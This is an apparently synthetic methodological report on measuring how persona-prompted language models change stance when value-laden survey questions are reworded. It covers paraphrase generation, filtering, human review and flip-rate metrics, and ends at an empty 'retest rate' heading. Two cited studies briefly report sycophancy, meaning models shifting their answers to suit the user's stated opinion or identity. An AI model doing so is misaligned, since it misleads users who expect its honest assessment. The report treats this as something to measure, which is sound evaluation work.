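# How Rewording a Question Changes the Value-Laden Answers of Persona-Prompted Language Models

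## What the test measures

A persona prompt instructs a large language model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a retired teacher, a strong Republican or somebody who cares more about tradition than about success. Researchers use such prompts to simulate survey respondents, and developers use similar ones to fit an assistant to its user. In both cases, the answers should follow from the persona's description, but they also depend to some degree on how the question is phrased. To measure that dependence with a rewording test, the tester keeps the description fixed, rewords the question and checks whether the answer switches to the opposite position.

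Suppose a persona prompt includes the line "In your life, respecting traditions and customs is very important to you." The line follows a pattern from *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026), which rates six broad values for each simulated respondent as not very, somewhat or very important. The tester asks the model a question from *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?", and the model answers no. The tester then keeps the persona but changes the question to "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?", and the model answers yes. This change of sides, with the same persona and the same issue, is a flip.

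The line about tradition is the value profile, the part of the persona prompt that states what the person values. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a plain-language description that a model writes from a person's earlier ratings. A list of scores on named values can serve the same purpose. Most persona prompts also contain demographics (age, education, party), which are worth separating from the values. In four of the five datasets where Sorensen and colleagues could compare the two, value profiles carried more information than demographics about how individuals would answer. The exception was a set of US opinion questions, where political affiliation was highly predictive.

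A stance is the side an answer takes: support, oppose or neutral. A yes doesn't always mean support. Moore and colleagues count a yes to "Do you support the concept of factory farming?" as opposition to animal rights, so someone has to record which stance each answer represents for every question.

The model also has a default stance, the one it takes without a persona prompt. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) uses two templates for the same survey questions, one with a persona and one without. If the model opposes euthanasia under both, the persona's "no" is weak evidence that the line about tradition had any effect. If the model supports euthanasia by default, the flip in the example could be a return to that default because the second wording weakened the persona's effect.

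### From probabilities to a stance

Before a language model answers, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). When the prompt offers numbered options, nearly all the probability can fall on those numbers. In the two open models that Bang and colleagues ran, the option numbers received more than 99% of the probability on average. A tester can then take the most likely option, as Moore and colleagues do, or draw one at random in proportion to its probability, as Bang and colleagues do. The interface through which Bang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol didn't provide probabilities, so they had only the answers the model happened to give.

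A flip is a change in the persona's most likely answer, so counting flips doesn't measure how far the probabilities move. Suppose a persona is 52% likely to answer no and 48% likely to answer yes, and rewording the question moves four points from no to yes. That small shift produces a flip, while a persona that drops from 95% no to 75% shifts five times as far without flipping. If the tester samples answers, two answers from the 52% persona to the same prompt will differ about half the time, so a flip count means little without the same count for identical prompts.

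The share of flips that are near-ties like this one seems to vary by model. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorted changed decisions by whether the probabilities had shifted by more or less than 15 percentage points between two options. Under plain paraphrase, most flips in Llama 3.1 8B fell below that threshold, while most in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B were above it. All three models are small and old, so the split may not carry over to current models, but it does show that not every flip is a near-tie.

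*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar result when the pressure comes from a user who voices the opposite opinion. The effect was about 40 percentage points larger on questions where the model was close to its decision boundary. But in the models that moved most, questions they were certain about still accounted for about half of the total effect.

### Terms

Researchers have not settled on a shared vocabulary. Moore and colleagues use the term "consistency", while Bang and colleagues use "reliability". "Flip rate" can mean how often answers change after rewording in one paper and after user pushback in another. This report uses each of the terms below in only one sense.

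| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Persona prompt | An instruction that tells the model to answer as a described person or character |
| Value profile | The part of a persona prompt that states what the person values, in words or as scores |
| Stance | The side an answer takes on a question: support, oppose or neutral |
| Default stance | The stance the model takes without a persona prompt |
| Question rewording | A change to the wording of the question that keeps its meaning, while the persona prompt stays fixed |
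| Prompt rewording | A change to the wording of the persona prompt or answering instruction, while the question stays fixed |
| Flip | A change of stance between two wordings of one question |
| Flip rate | The share of comparisons that are flips; the figure means nothing until one knows which answers the tester compared |
| Retest rate | The flip rate when the tester simply asks the identical prompt again |
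| Excess flip rate | The flip rate under rewording minus the retest rate |
| Steering strength | How forcefully a prompt pushes the model toward a value profile, for instance by stated intensity, detail or explicit instruction |
| Fidelity | How closely a persona's answers match those of real people who fit the description, or the stated profile where there are no such people |

### Where the questions come from

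Many tests borrow their questions from surveys made for people. The biggest is the World Values Survey, which has run since 1981 in over 120 countries and, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page, began its eighth wave in 2024. Its euthanasia item asks respondents to choose a number from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Beckers (2012) criticised the item's definition of euthanasia, "terminating the life of the incurably sick", as vague. To turn the ten numbers into stances for or against, researchers have to divide the scale. The obvious place is between 5 and 6, but that is right next to the most common US answer. In the seventh wave, 455 of 2,596 US respondents chose 5, according to the raw counts in *Justifiable*, an entry in the International Household Survey Network's data catalogue. With this cut, a persona that moves from 5 to 6 counts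 as having changed its stance, while a larger move from 1 to 5 doesn't count.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values groups them by the motive behind them, such as tradition, security or achievement. The original version has ten values and a 2012 refinement has 19, arranged in a circle where neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. His Portrait Values Questionnaire measures them indirectly. Each item describes a person ("Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her"), and respondents rate how much they are like that person. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, gave the 57-item version to 959 Americans, averaged each person's ratings for each value and compared those averages with the person's own mean rating. The questionnaire can therefore supply either the test questions or the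 value profile, but a test that uses it for both comes close to having the model repeat its own prompt.

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of political statements to agree or disagree with. Researchers have paraphrased its statements, and *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) cites work in which some paraphrases reversed a model's answer. Many of the other questions come from opinion polls, often through existing datasets. OpinionQA draws on a panel run by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and GlobalOpinionQA combines Pew questions with questions from the World Values Survey.

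### What counts as a rewording

Question rewording changes the question's wording but not the persona. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) does this with simulated shoppers. The model keeps the same profile (59, female, professor, high income, single) and reads a customer's remark, either "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers" or "I'm looking to purchase some new trainers". It then indicates whether it would be interested in the product.

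Prompt rewording changes the text around a question but not the question itself. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) varied the instruction telling the model to answer as the persona would, and found only a modest effect on performance. This result is no evidence of how the same personas would respond to a reworded question.

People understandably confuse rewording the question with rewording the rest of the prompt, because the model receives persona, instruction, question and options as one stretch of text, and papers tend to call any change to that text a "prompt perturbation". Helm and Priebe use the phrase in their title, though they reword the customer's remark. Some studies also reword both. Bang and colleagues tried five wordings of an instruction to hold mixed views, but tested question wording only in a separate check, where they repeated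 their survey with reworded questions.

A reworded value profile may describe a slightly different person. If "very important to you" becomes "sacred to you", a new answer could well be the right one. Keeping the persona fixed word for word rules out that explanation for a changed answer. Even one word in a persona prompt can change who the persona is. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) compares "You are a CFO", which gives the model the role, with "I am a CFO", which describes the user. It scores a shift under "I am" as sycophancy, meaning that the model adjusts its answer to suit the person it is talking to.

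Some apparent rewordings actually change the question, and a new frame is the hardest case to classify. Hwang and colleagues turn "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate", and they treat the versions as equivalent because the underlying facts stay the same. This seems too strict for a persona with a value profile. Someone who values self-direction has a reason to answer differently when the question mentions open debate, so a model that changes its answer accordingly is arguably portraying the persona correctly. Hwang and colleagues also ran plain paraphrases as a separate baseline, and the value-laden frames changed more decisions than the paraphrases in all three of their main models.

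Negating a question reverses the answer a steady persona should give. If it says no to "Is euthanasia morally acceptable?", it should say yes to "Is euthanasia morally unacceptable?" In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), researchers asked models whether using a tool was a wise choice, then whether it was unwise or a mistake. Five of the models said yes to "wise" on 19–36% of questions and yes to the reversed wordings on 75–90%, which is the same cautious stance. Four others reversed their overall leaning under all three negative wordings, so their apparent caution was at least partly a preference for answering "no". A tester who treats negations as paraphrases will count that preference as sensitivity to wording.

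Moore and colleagues treat translations as a separate category because they expect imperfect translation to add some noise. They also separate related questions, since a person can find euthanasia wrong and still want it legal. Open-ended versions, where the model writes arguments and another model judges which side they favour, are separate too. Paraphrases in the same language can also change a question's meaning. When they checked 657 English paraphrases on controversial topics by hand, they threw out three for subtle changes of meaning. In one pair, the first question was whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the second was whether offering one is the government's responsibility. A person could say yes to the first and no to the second.

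A test can also change the meaning deliberately, as a control. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) paraphrased clinical cases and also reversed their value content, for instance by swapping which treatment the patient preferred. The reversals changed decisions far more often than the paraphrases did, as they should.

### Two uses and what a flip costs

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes following a stated perspective from matching how often each answer occurs in a real population, two goals that persona prompts often serve at once. Success at one doesn't establish success at the other. In the paper's example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose an option, and a model that swaps the two groups' percentages still gets the overall 50% right. Fidelity therefore has to mean something different for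 an assistant that follows one user's values than for a simulated survey.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system picks out the two values that matter most for a given user and request, then steers the assistant's advice toward them. In a sample of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, a quarter of the requests for personal advice involved a conflict between values. A user with such a problem typically asks once, in whatever words come to mind. If another phrasing would have produced the opposite advice about, say, a dying parent's treatment, then the phrasing determined the advice, rather than the user's values. The user can't notice this, because they see only one answer.

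Researchers use simulated respondents' answers in aggregate, so flips matter when they distort the totals. Flips in random directions partly cancel in a poll's overall percentages, but they look like changes of opinion when a researcher surveys the same personas twice. Bang and colleagues found that standard kinds of persona on a Qwen model changed sides between two identical runs of a question about twice as often as real people did over ten days. On Google's Gemma 4, nearly all kinds of persona changed sides less often than people. The wording was the same in both runs, so rewording would add further flips.

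Flips in the same direction don't cancel out. Helm and Priebe split 50 rewordings of the sneaker message into two halves and compared the halves as if they advertised different products. Standard significance tests should raise a false alarm 5% of the time in this comparison, but in the worst settings they did so more than 80% of the time, because in most of the ten models a given rewording tended to push many personas the same way. Adding personas made the false alarms more frequent, since each new persona received the same slanted wording.

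## Writing rewordings that keep the meaning

A changed answer counts against a persona only if both wordings call for the same judgement. A tester can at least check that two versions of a factual question have the same correct answer, but a value question has no correct answer to check, so the tester has to decide from the words alone whether the versions are equivalent. Pollsters learned long before language models existed that this is harder than it looks.

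### Why value questions are hard to paraphrase

In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment in *Public Opinion Quarterly* that survey researchers still cite. Interviewers put this question to one random half of the sample: "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" For everyone else, "forbid" replaced "allow" (CBS News gives both wordings). *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, an article on later experiments with the same two verbs, reports that 75% opposed the speeches when asked about allowing them, but only 54% when asked about forbidding them. The two shares should have been about equal, since refusing to allow a speech seems to be the same as forbidding it.

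If the two halves were alike, at least 21 in every 100 people opposed allowing the speeches but wouldn't support a ban, which is a coherent position. Rugg's explanation, which appears in Macmillan's textbook figure *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. Chessa and Holleman later suggested that people want to be more certain before they agree to a ban. On either explanation, the two questions differ slightly, so a persona that values both order and freedom might well say no to each. Some apparent flips are therefore reasonable responses to a changed question.

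The choice of verb can also affect how people respond to arguments. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes three experiments in which a total of 655 participants read arguments for and against genetically modified crops, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. Participants considering whether to forbid something moved further from their initial attitude than those considering whether to allow it. If something similar happens in a model that writes out its reasons before it answers, the verb could change those reasons as well as the answer.

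Models may not respond to rewording the way people do. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on allow/forbid pairs and other classic wording experiments. According to Moore and colleagues' summary, the fine-tuned Llama 2 models and GPT-3.5 did not show a variety of the biases found in people. Those models are now three years old. Matching answers from a model also don't make the "allow" and "forbid" questions equivalent, because equivalence depends on what the words mean to the people whose values the persona is supposed to have.

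Many nouns and adjectives in value questions also carry approval or blame, as in "assisted dying" versus "mercy killing", or "undocumented" versus "illegal" immigrants. Mentioning who backs a policy has the same effect. AAPOR, the American association of survey researchers, gives the example "Do you support President Bush's decision to send additional troops to Iraq?" and suggests asking whether people favour or oppose sending the troops. A persona prompt that describes a strong Republican gives the model a good reason to answer those two versions differently.

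Abstract words cause a less obvious problem because they already have several meanings. Tom W. Smith, of the National Opinion Research Center, found that people understood "confidence" in four ways: as trust, as capability, as attention to the common good, and as following the respondent's own interest. He also cites work by Fee, who found four meanings of "big government". So a tester who changes "confidence in the courts" to "trust in the courts" has picked one of four meanings, even though most thesauruses would list the two words as synonyms.

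Gallup points out that a person who opposes abortion may express this differently from question to question, but will very probably keep answering questions about abortion rights in the negative. A persona with strong values relevant to the question should be similarly steady across wordings that are close but not equivalent. Such wordings are more likely to change the answers of personas whose values conflict, and those tend to be the interesting personas.

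### Choosing items and fixing what may change

The first step is to choose items that each cover one issue and have an answer that clearly represents a stance. Moore and colleagues deleted the topic "Education Reform" because its questions had too little to do with each other. One was about whether US education needs significant reform, and another was about whether standardised tests measure ability well. A proposal for a particular law is easier to reword than a question about "authority" or "progress", because a paraphrase is less likely to change its meaning. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) took 239 policy statements from voting advice applications (online tools that match voters with parties) in seven European countries.

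Next the tester writes down which parts may change. These can include individual words, the syntax and the question stem (the part before the answer options), but not the options themselves, because changing those affects the answers on its own. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis that turned World Values Survey items into prompts for Google's 2022 language models, gives an example from a question about how important family is. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. Removing "not at all important", which itself had hardly any probability, might change those figures to 75% and 15%. The models also favored some labels over others, such as "somewhat important" over "moderately important".

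If a question and its answer options change together, nobody can tell which change moved the answer. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), researchers simulated respondents to the American National Election Studies and rephrased the questions, aiming to keep their meaning. For several items they also relabelled the options, and they note that this condition mixes the two changes. They chose neutral and third-person phrasings because these reduce socially desirable answers in people. That suited their purpose, but phrasings chosen because they change people's answers are poor candidates for a study that needs equivalent questions.

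The form of the question should stay fixed as well. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models share people's known tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, which is called acquiescence. It treats five forms of one question as separate conditions, including a choice between two labels ("Valid" or "Void"), a yes/no question about the first label, and a request to agree with it. Turning a choice between two positions into a yes/no question therefore changes the options and may add a bias.

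Rewordings should also avoid negation. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) instructed its paraphrasing model to do so. A stem that leans one way is a milder version of the same problem. Johnson asked Google's PaLM model "How important is religion in your life?", then asked again with "unimportant" in place of "important", and found the answers sensitive to the change. The balanced stem "How important or unimportant is religion in your life?" avoids the lean, but every rewording in the set should then start from it, so that the set doesn't mix balanced and leaning stems.

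When items come from a battery, a run of survey questions that differ in only two or three words (how important is family, how important is work, and so on), their rewordings should differ in the same two or three words. Otherwise, a comparison between the family item and the work item becomes partly a comparison between two phrasings. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) includes this rule in its paraphrasing prompt, which also requires that the original response options still match. It used the paraphrases to describe people in persona prompts, not to test anything, but the rule also applies to tests of rewording.

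### Generating the variants

Writing variants by hand gives the most control. Ceron and colleagues had native speakers write the versions that reverse a statement's meaning. They told the writers to change the main verb if possible, otherwise the key adjective, and otherwise to make the smallest change that inverts the meaning. Those reversals are controls, but a similar list of permitted changes would work for variants that keep the meaning, and it makes the work of different writers comparable. However, writing by hand is slow, and one person's variants tend to sound alike.

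Most researchers now have a language model write the rewordings. The fullest example on value questions is ValueConsistency, a dataset built by Moore and colleagues. They prompted GPT-4 for controversial and uncontroversial topics in the United States, China, Germany and Japan, then for four or five questions on each topic. GPT-4 also wrote about five wordings of each question, the possible answers and the stance that each answer represents, and translated the questions. The dataset has 8,005 questions, including 3,793 in their original language. Two of the researchers read English versions of all the unique topics, questions and answers, deleted vague ones and corrected stances that didn't match.

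This method is practical for thousands of items, but the paraphrases can stay too close to the original. In the euthanasia pair, only the opening changes, from "Do you think that" to "In your view". This preserves the meaning, but a consistent answer shows only that the model is robust to a different opening. The researchers also caution that GPT-4's questions and paraphrases may not represent the broader range of possible ones. Using a second model to write some of the paraphrases is an easy precaution.

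Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found a different failure when they reworded questions from OpinionQA, the dataset of Pew polls. They needed many versions of each question to train models, not to test personas, but they documented their procedure unusually well. Some OpinionQA stems are sentence fragments that the answer options complete. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol such a stem without its options, the model misread the question, and none of its five rewrites could be answered with the original options. When they included the options, all five rewrites worked. This is one example, not a measured success rate, but including the options is easy.

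They prompt a model with the survey question and its numbered options, and ask for a set number of sentences that have different structures but the same meaning. The original options must remain the natural answers to each sentence. The model may rewrite only the question and must not repeat the options. In a second prompt, they give Qwen3-8B, a small open model, one rewritten question with the options and ask for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether the options make sense as answers.

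Liu and colleagues then expanded each set with synonyms. They picked out the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each paraphrase, had GPT-5.6 Sol suggest five synonyms for each word, and substituted them. The synonym prompt contains the word and its part of speech but not the sentence, so some of the synonyms don't fit. "Please select the statement that more closely reflects your own views" became "Please elect the statement that more nearly reflects your personal views", and another variant asked respondents to select a "remark" that reflects their "particular standpoints". Odd English like this may do no harm in training data, but in a rewording test it adds a second explanation for every flipped answer, since the model may be reacting to the strange prose.

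Graded rewording aims to control how much of the text changes. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* used GPT-5.2 to split each clinical case into a neutral scaffold and the phrases that carry a value, such as a patient's stated wish. The study generated ten paraphrases of each phrase at five levels, from 20% to 100% of the words changed, and put each paraphrase back into the scaffold with the other phrases untouched. This reworded the description of the case, not the question about it. The design has an advantage over changing "Do you think that" to "In your view" because it rewords the phrases that carry the values.

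But the share of words changed is a poor measure of how much the meaning differs. Rugg replaced one word in twelve (8%), well below the lowest of the five levels, and opposition to the speeches fell by 21 points. In the clinical cases, the share of words changed explained less than 0.3% of the variation in flip rates. Grading rewordings by the share of words changed can show that a result doesn't depend on how heavily the tester edited, but their meaning still needs a separate check.

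Johnson used a fixed set of 6 to 20 paraphrases for each World Values Survey item. The set for the family question included a request to rate how important family is and a question about how much it matters. With fixed sets, different models and personas can be given identical wordings, which any comparison between them requires. Johnson then averaged the answer probabilities over each set to get a steadier estimate. A rewording test must leave out the averaging, because it hides answers that flip between wordings. Averaging also doesn't remove a slant that most of the paraphrases share, which was the problem with Helm and Priebe's sneaker messages.

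Johnson's variants also included differences too small to count as paraphrases, such as "God" with or without a capital letter and "organisation" or "organization". Both changed the models' answers in some cases. Such variants are good additions to a set because they barely change the question's meaning, though a British spelling might hint at a British respondent. Johnson used only English because machine translation could shift the meaning of delicate survey items. Back-translation, which produces a paraphrase by translating a sentence into another language and back again, carries that risk twice.

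### Filtering out the failures

Automatic filters remove the worst candidates before anyone reads them. The usual filter measures how similar each candidate is to the original sentence. A model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the filter computes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Liu and colleagues kept paraphrases with a cosine of at least 0.80, a cut-off they took from earlier work. They applied the same cut-off to the synonym variants, and the sentence about electing a statement passed it.

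High similarity scores can also overstate how well rewordings keep the meaning. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) rewords the instructions given to models that grade other models' output, so it concerns prompt rewording rather than question rewording. The reworded instructions had an average similarity of 0.93. When people judged whether the instructions set the same task, the average was 76 out of 100. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and 76 is a respectable score, but a tester who saw only the 0.93 would probably have seen no need to check further.

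The options check that Liu and colleagues added catches a different error, rewrites that no longer fit their answer options. It belongs in the procedure, but it doesn't show whether a rewrite still asks the same question, which a tester needs to know. A rewrite could reverse the question and still pass, because "Should abortion be legal?" and "Should abortion be illegal?" both take yes or no as an answer. It could also pass after changing the question from one about morality to one about law.

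Entailment is closer to what the tester wants. A model trained to detect entailment judges whether one sentence follows from another, and two sentences mean the same only if each follows from the other. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which covers mathematics and factual questions, combined an entailment filter with a second check by a language model and with human judgement. The researchers repeated their analysis under stricter and looser validation rules, which left an average of 4.4 to 8.4 paraphrases per question, and found the same patterns of instability each time.

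That last idea is worth copying for value questions, where it would be even more informative. If a persona flips on 12% of comparisons with a lenient filter and on 4% with a strict one, most of the flips probably came from rewordings that changed the question. If the rate barely changes, that explanation becomes much less plausible.

### Having people check

Filters can't determine whether "responsibility" and "should" mean the same thing, so someone has to read the paraphrases that pass. Researchers differ widely in how many they read. Moore and colleagues read every English paraphrase and dropped three of 657 on controversial topics and none of 396 on uncontroversial ones. Ceron and colleagues had ChatGPT write three paraphrases of each statement. Native speakers checked 60 of these, covering 20 statements, and found them all correct.

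By a standard rule of thumb, finding no errors in a sample of 60 paraphrases is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. With three paraphrases for each of 239 statements, that would mean roughly 36 faulty ones. The native speakers also read paraphrases in the original languages, whereas the models in the study read English versions. If genuine flips are rare, a few dozen bad paraphrases could account for many of the flips that a tester counts, so it makes sense to read every paraphrase when the set is small.

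The citizenship pair that Moore and colleagues dropped shows what to look for when checking a rewording. One version begins "Is it the government's responsibility to offer a route to citizenship", and the other begins "Should the government provide a path to citizenship". Besides their opening words, the two versions differ in three places. Changing "offer" to "provide" is harmless, and so is changing "residing in the country" to "currently living in the country". Changing "route" to "path" is nearly harmless, although "path to citizenship" is the stock phrase in American politics, which might matter to a model trained on a lot of American political text.

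The fourth difference changes the meaning. Calling something the government's responsibility means that the government owes it, while "should" also covers what would be wise, kind, or good for the economy. Someone who believes in compassion and in a limited state could say yes to "should" and no to "responsibility". But a person who thinks the government has a duty to do something will nearly always think it should do it, so the "responsibility" sentence entails the "should" sentence and not the reverse. An entailment check in both directions ought to catch this, but a similarity score very likely wouldn't, because the sentences share so much. Putting "should" back and keeping the three small changes would fix the rewording.

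For the other languages, Moore and colleagues recruited 546 people who were fluent in English and in Chinese, German or Japanese. Each person saw the paraphrases of a single question in the original language and answered yes or no to "Are all these questions asking the same thing?" They rated the sets as equivalent significantly more often than chance. This is a weak test, because chance is 50% and a dataset could beat that with a fair number of bad sets. A yes/no answer about a whole set also doesn't show which wording differs from the rest.

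Reviewers should see both wordings and be asked whether a sensible person could say yes to one and no to the other. This works better than asking whether the two are the same, because it makes reviewers look for a difference when they would otherwise be more likely to skim. People with different politics will find different counterexamples, so a panel whose members share the same politics is a weak check on political items. *Same Question, Different Answers* used five annotators for about 1,250 pairs, which suggests that the labour is manageable.

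The most direct check is to ask people the different wordings and compare their answers. Moore and colleagues gave 81 participants every paraphrase of one question per topic, mainly to get a human baseline for the models. Such data can also reveal a bad paraphrase if many people change their answer at the same wording. But people who see five versions in a row notice the repetition and may answer consistently out of pride. Rugg's split ballot avoids this by showing each person only one version. It is expensive, since an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two wordings requires about 390 people per wording. Few testers will do this for every item, but it could be worth the money for the handful on which a conclusion rests.

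### Recording what was dropped

Readers can learn little from a published flip rate unless they can see which rewordings were kept. The record should include every candidate, the model and prompt that produced it and, if it was rejected, which filter or reader rejected it and why. Liu and colleagues set a good example in labelling where their paraphrases came from. For four questions, fewer than five generated paraphrases passed their checks, so they wrote the missing ones by hand and marked them as manual in the released data.

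Refusals to reword a question also need to be recorded. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, the paraphrasing model declined to reword 31 of 53,966 benchmark questions, typically because of explicit language or content that triggered its safety training. That number is negligible for a general benchmark, but a survey of values is full of questions about suicide, abortion, sex and violence. Refusals there would fall on some of the most contested items, so dropping them silently would make the test easier. Uneven numbers of variants also matter, because an item with ten surviving wordings yields 45 pairs to compare, while an item with three yields only three. The set has to be final before the first persona answers, because discarding a "bad paraphrase" after seeing that it caused a flip biases the results toward stability.

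### A worked set

The table shows five rewordings of a question from ValueConsistency, "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?", which has the options yes and no. The first rewording comes from Moore and colleagues, and the other four are new.

| Rewording | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable? | Accept | Only the opening changes. The act, the standard and the options stay the same. |
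| Would you say that euthanasia is morally acceptable? | Accept | "Would you say" requests an opinion, as "do you think" does. |
| Is euthanasia something you consider morally acceptable? | Accept | The word order changes, but a yes still endorses the same claim. |
| Do you think that mercy killing is morally acceptable? | Reject | "Mercy" suggests approval and "killing" suggests blame, so the new noun argues a case. |
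| Do you think that euthanasia can be morally justified? | Reject | One extreme case is enough for a yes. Someone who opposes euthanasia in general could agree. |

The last rewording is the easiest to accept by mistake because it is fluent, its options fit, and it would probably score high on similarity. A persona that strongly values tradition could answer no to the original and yes to this version with no change in its views.

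All three accepted rewordings keep "euthanasia" and "morally acceptable", so they test only whether the model reacts to changes in the rest of the sentence. A tester could also replace "morally acceptable" with "ethically acceptable", but careful readers may disagree about whether the two mean the same thing, so wordings like that belong in a second set with its own flip rate.

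## Counting changes of stance and separating them from chance

Suppose a tester asks a persona about euthanasia in five wordings, and it says yes to four of them and no to the fifth. Depending on the measure, that result counts as 20%, 40% or 100% inconsistency. The persona might also have said no once if the tester had asked the identical question five times, so none of these figures shows that the wording caused the no.

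### One split, several scores

Under the strictest measure, a question is unstable if any wording in the set produces a different stance, so this one scores 100%. The score grows with the size of the set. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found that the number of distinct answers models gave increased as the number of paraphrases rose from none to five. Chance alone would have that effect. If a persona gives a stray answer 5% of the time regardless of wording, 23% of questions will show at least one flip with five wordings, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. Scores from studies with sets of different sizes therefore aren't comparable.

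The share of answers that differ from the majority is a much milder measure, here one in five, or 20%. It is easy to explain but also easy to misread. With two stances it can never exceed 50%, so a persona at 20% is already well on the way to answering at random.

Pairwise disagreement is the share of all pairs of wordings that get different stances. Five wordings make ten pairs. If four wordings get the same stance and one gets a different stance, four of the ten pairs disagree, so the score is 40%. A 3–2 split would give 60%. On average, this measure doesn't depend on how many wordings the tester used, which makes it the best default for a flip rate.

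Many testers compare each rewording only with the original question. In the 4–1 case, this gives a change rate of 25% if the original is in the majority and 100% if it is the odd one out. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026), which is about extracting information from medical text, checked this shortcut on 50 examples and found a strong correlation with a measure that treats all wordings alike. This means that the two measures rank cases similarly, but their percentages can still differ.

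Fleiss' kappa starts from pairwise agreement and corrects it for the agreement that randomly shuffling the same answers would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Suppose every question in a test splits 4–1, giving an observed agreement of 60%. If yes and no are equally common overall, expected agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.20. If 80% of all answers are yes, expected agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to −0.25, although the personas are as steady as before. For the same observed agreement, kappa is therefore lower when most answers across the set of questions go the same way.

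The choice of agreement measure can make the same data look quite different. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) wrote five paraphrases of each dilemma and tested two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. At least four of the five answers matched in 75.9% of cases, and pairwise agreement was 81%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.56, conventionally considered "moderate".

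| Measure | Score for a 4–1 split | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Any flip in the set | 100% | How many wordings disagreed |
| Share off the majority | 20% | That 50% is the ceiling with two stances |
| Pairwise disagreement | 40% | Which wording was the odd one |
| Flips from the original | 25% or 100% | That the choice of original decides the score |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.20 or −0.25 in the examples above | The mix of answers across the other questions |
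| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.13, where an even split gives 0.22 | Which way the answers moved |

### Measures built on probabilities

The last row of the table uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is designed for probabilities rather than bare answers. It measures how far apart two probability distributions are by averaging how far each lies from their midpoint. To extend this to a set of wordings, Moore and colleagues find the central distribution with the smallest average divergence from all the others and report that average.

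The advantage of divergence is that flips between near-ties count for little. A drop from 95% no to 75% isn't a flip, but its divergence is about fifty times that of a drop from 52% to 48%, which is a flip. Moore and colleagues considered entropy, a common measure of disorder, and rejected it because it would use only the top answers. It would treat two hesitant opposite answers like two certain ones. Entropy also falls slowly as answers come to agree. When eight of nine answers match, it is still at about half its maximum.

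Comparing new results with theirs requires checking the units. They give the maximum as about 0.46 for two stances and 0.56 for three, but their printed formula gives 0.22 and 0.32 in natural logarithms. The reported maximums are the square roots of those numbers, so their charts apparently show square roots.

Comparing models with people is a bigger problem, because Moore and colleagues had probabilities for the models but only plain answers from their human participants. A person who switches from yes to no gets the maximum inconsistency score, while a model that moves from 60% yes to 40% yes scores close to zero. This could make models look steadier than people even if both were equally inconsistent. For a fair comparison, the tester would draw one answer per wording from the model and score it as if a person had given it.

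Bang and colleagues measure something else, which they call reliability. For each question, they divide the variation between personas by the total variation, meaning the variation between personas plus the variation within each persona's own answers:

reliability = variance between personas / (variance between personas + average variance within a persona)

Reliability is 1 if every persona always repeats its answer and 0 if the personas' answers differ only by chance. It suits simulated surveys, where the researcher needs to tell respondents apart, but it depends heavily on which personas are in the sample. If half the personas support a policy with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, reliability is 0.64. If all of them support it with probability 0.9, reliability is 0, even though each persona is just as likely to contradict itself as in the first sample.

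Reliability also rises when the researcher adds up the answers to several questions. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) had 200 Korean personas answer 14 items on three occasions and found a reliability-like coefficient of about 0.95 for the resulting scale scores. That is excellent for a scale score, but it doesn't show how often a persona changed its answer to a single item, because stray answers partly cancel out when they are added together.

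### The retest rate

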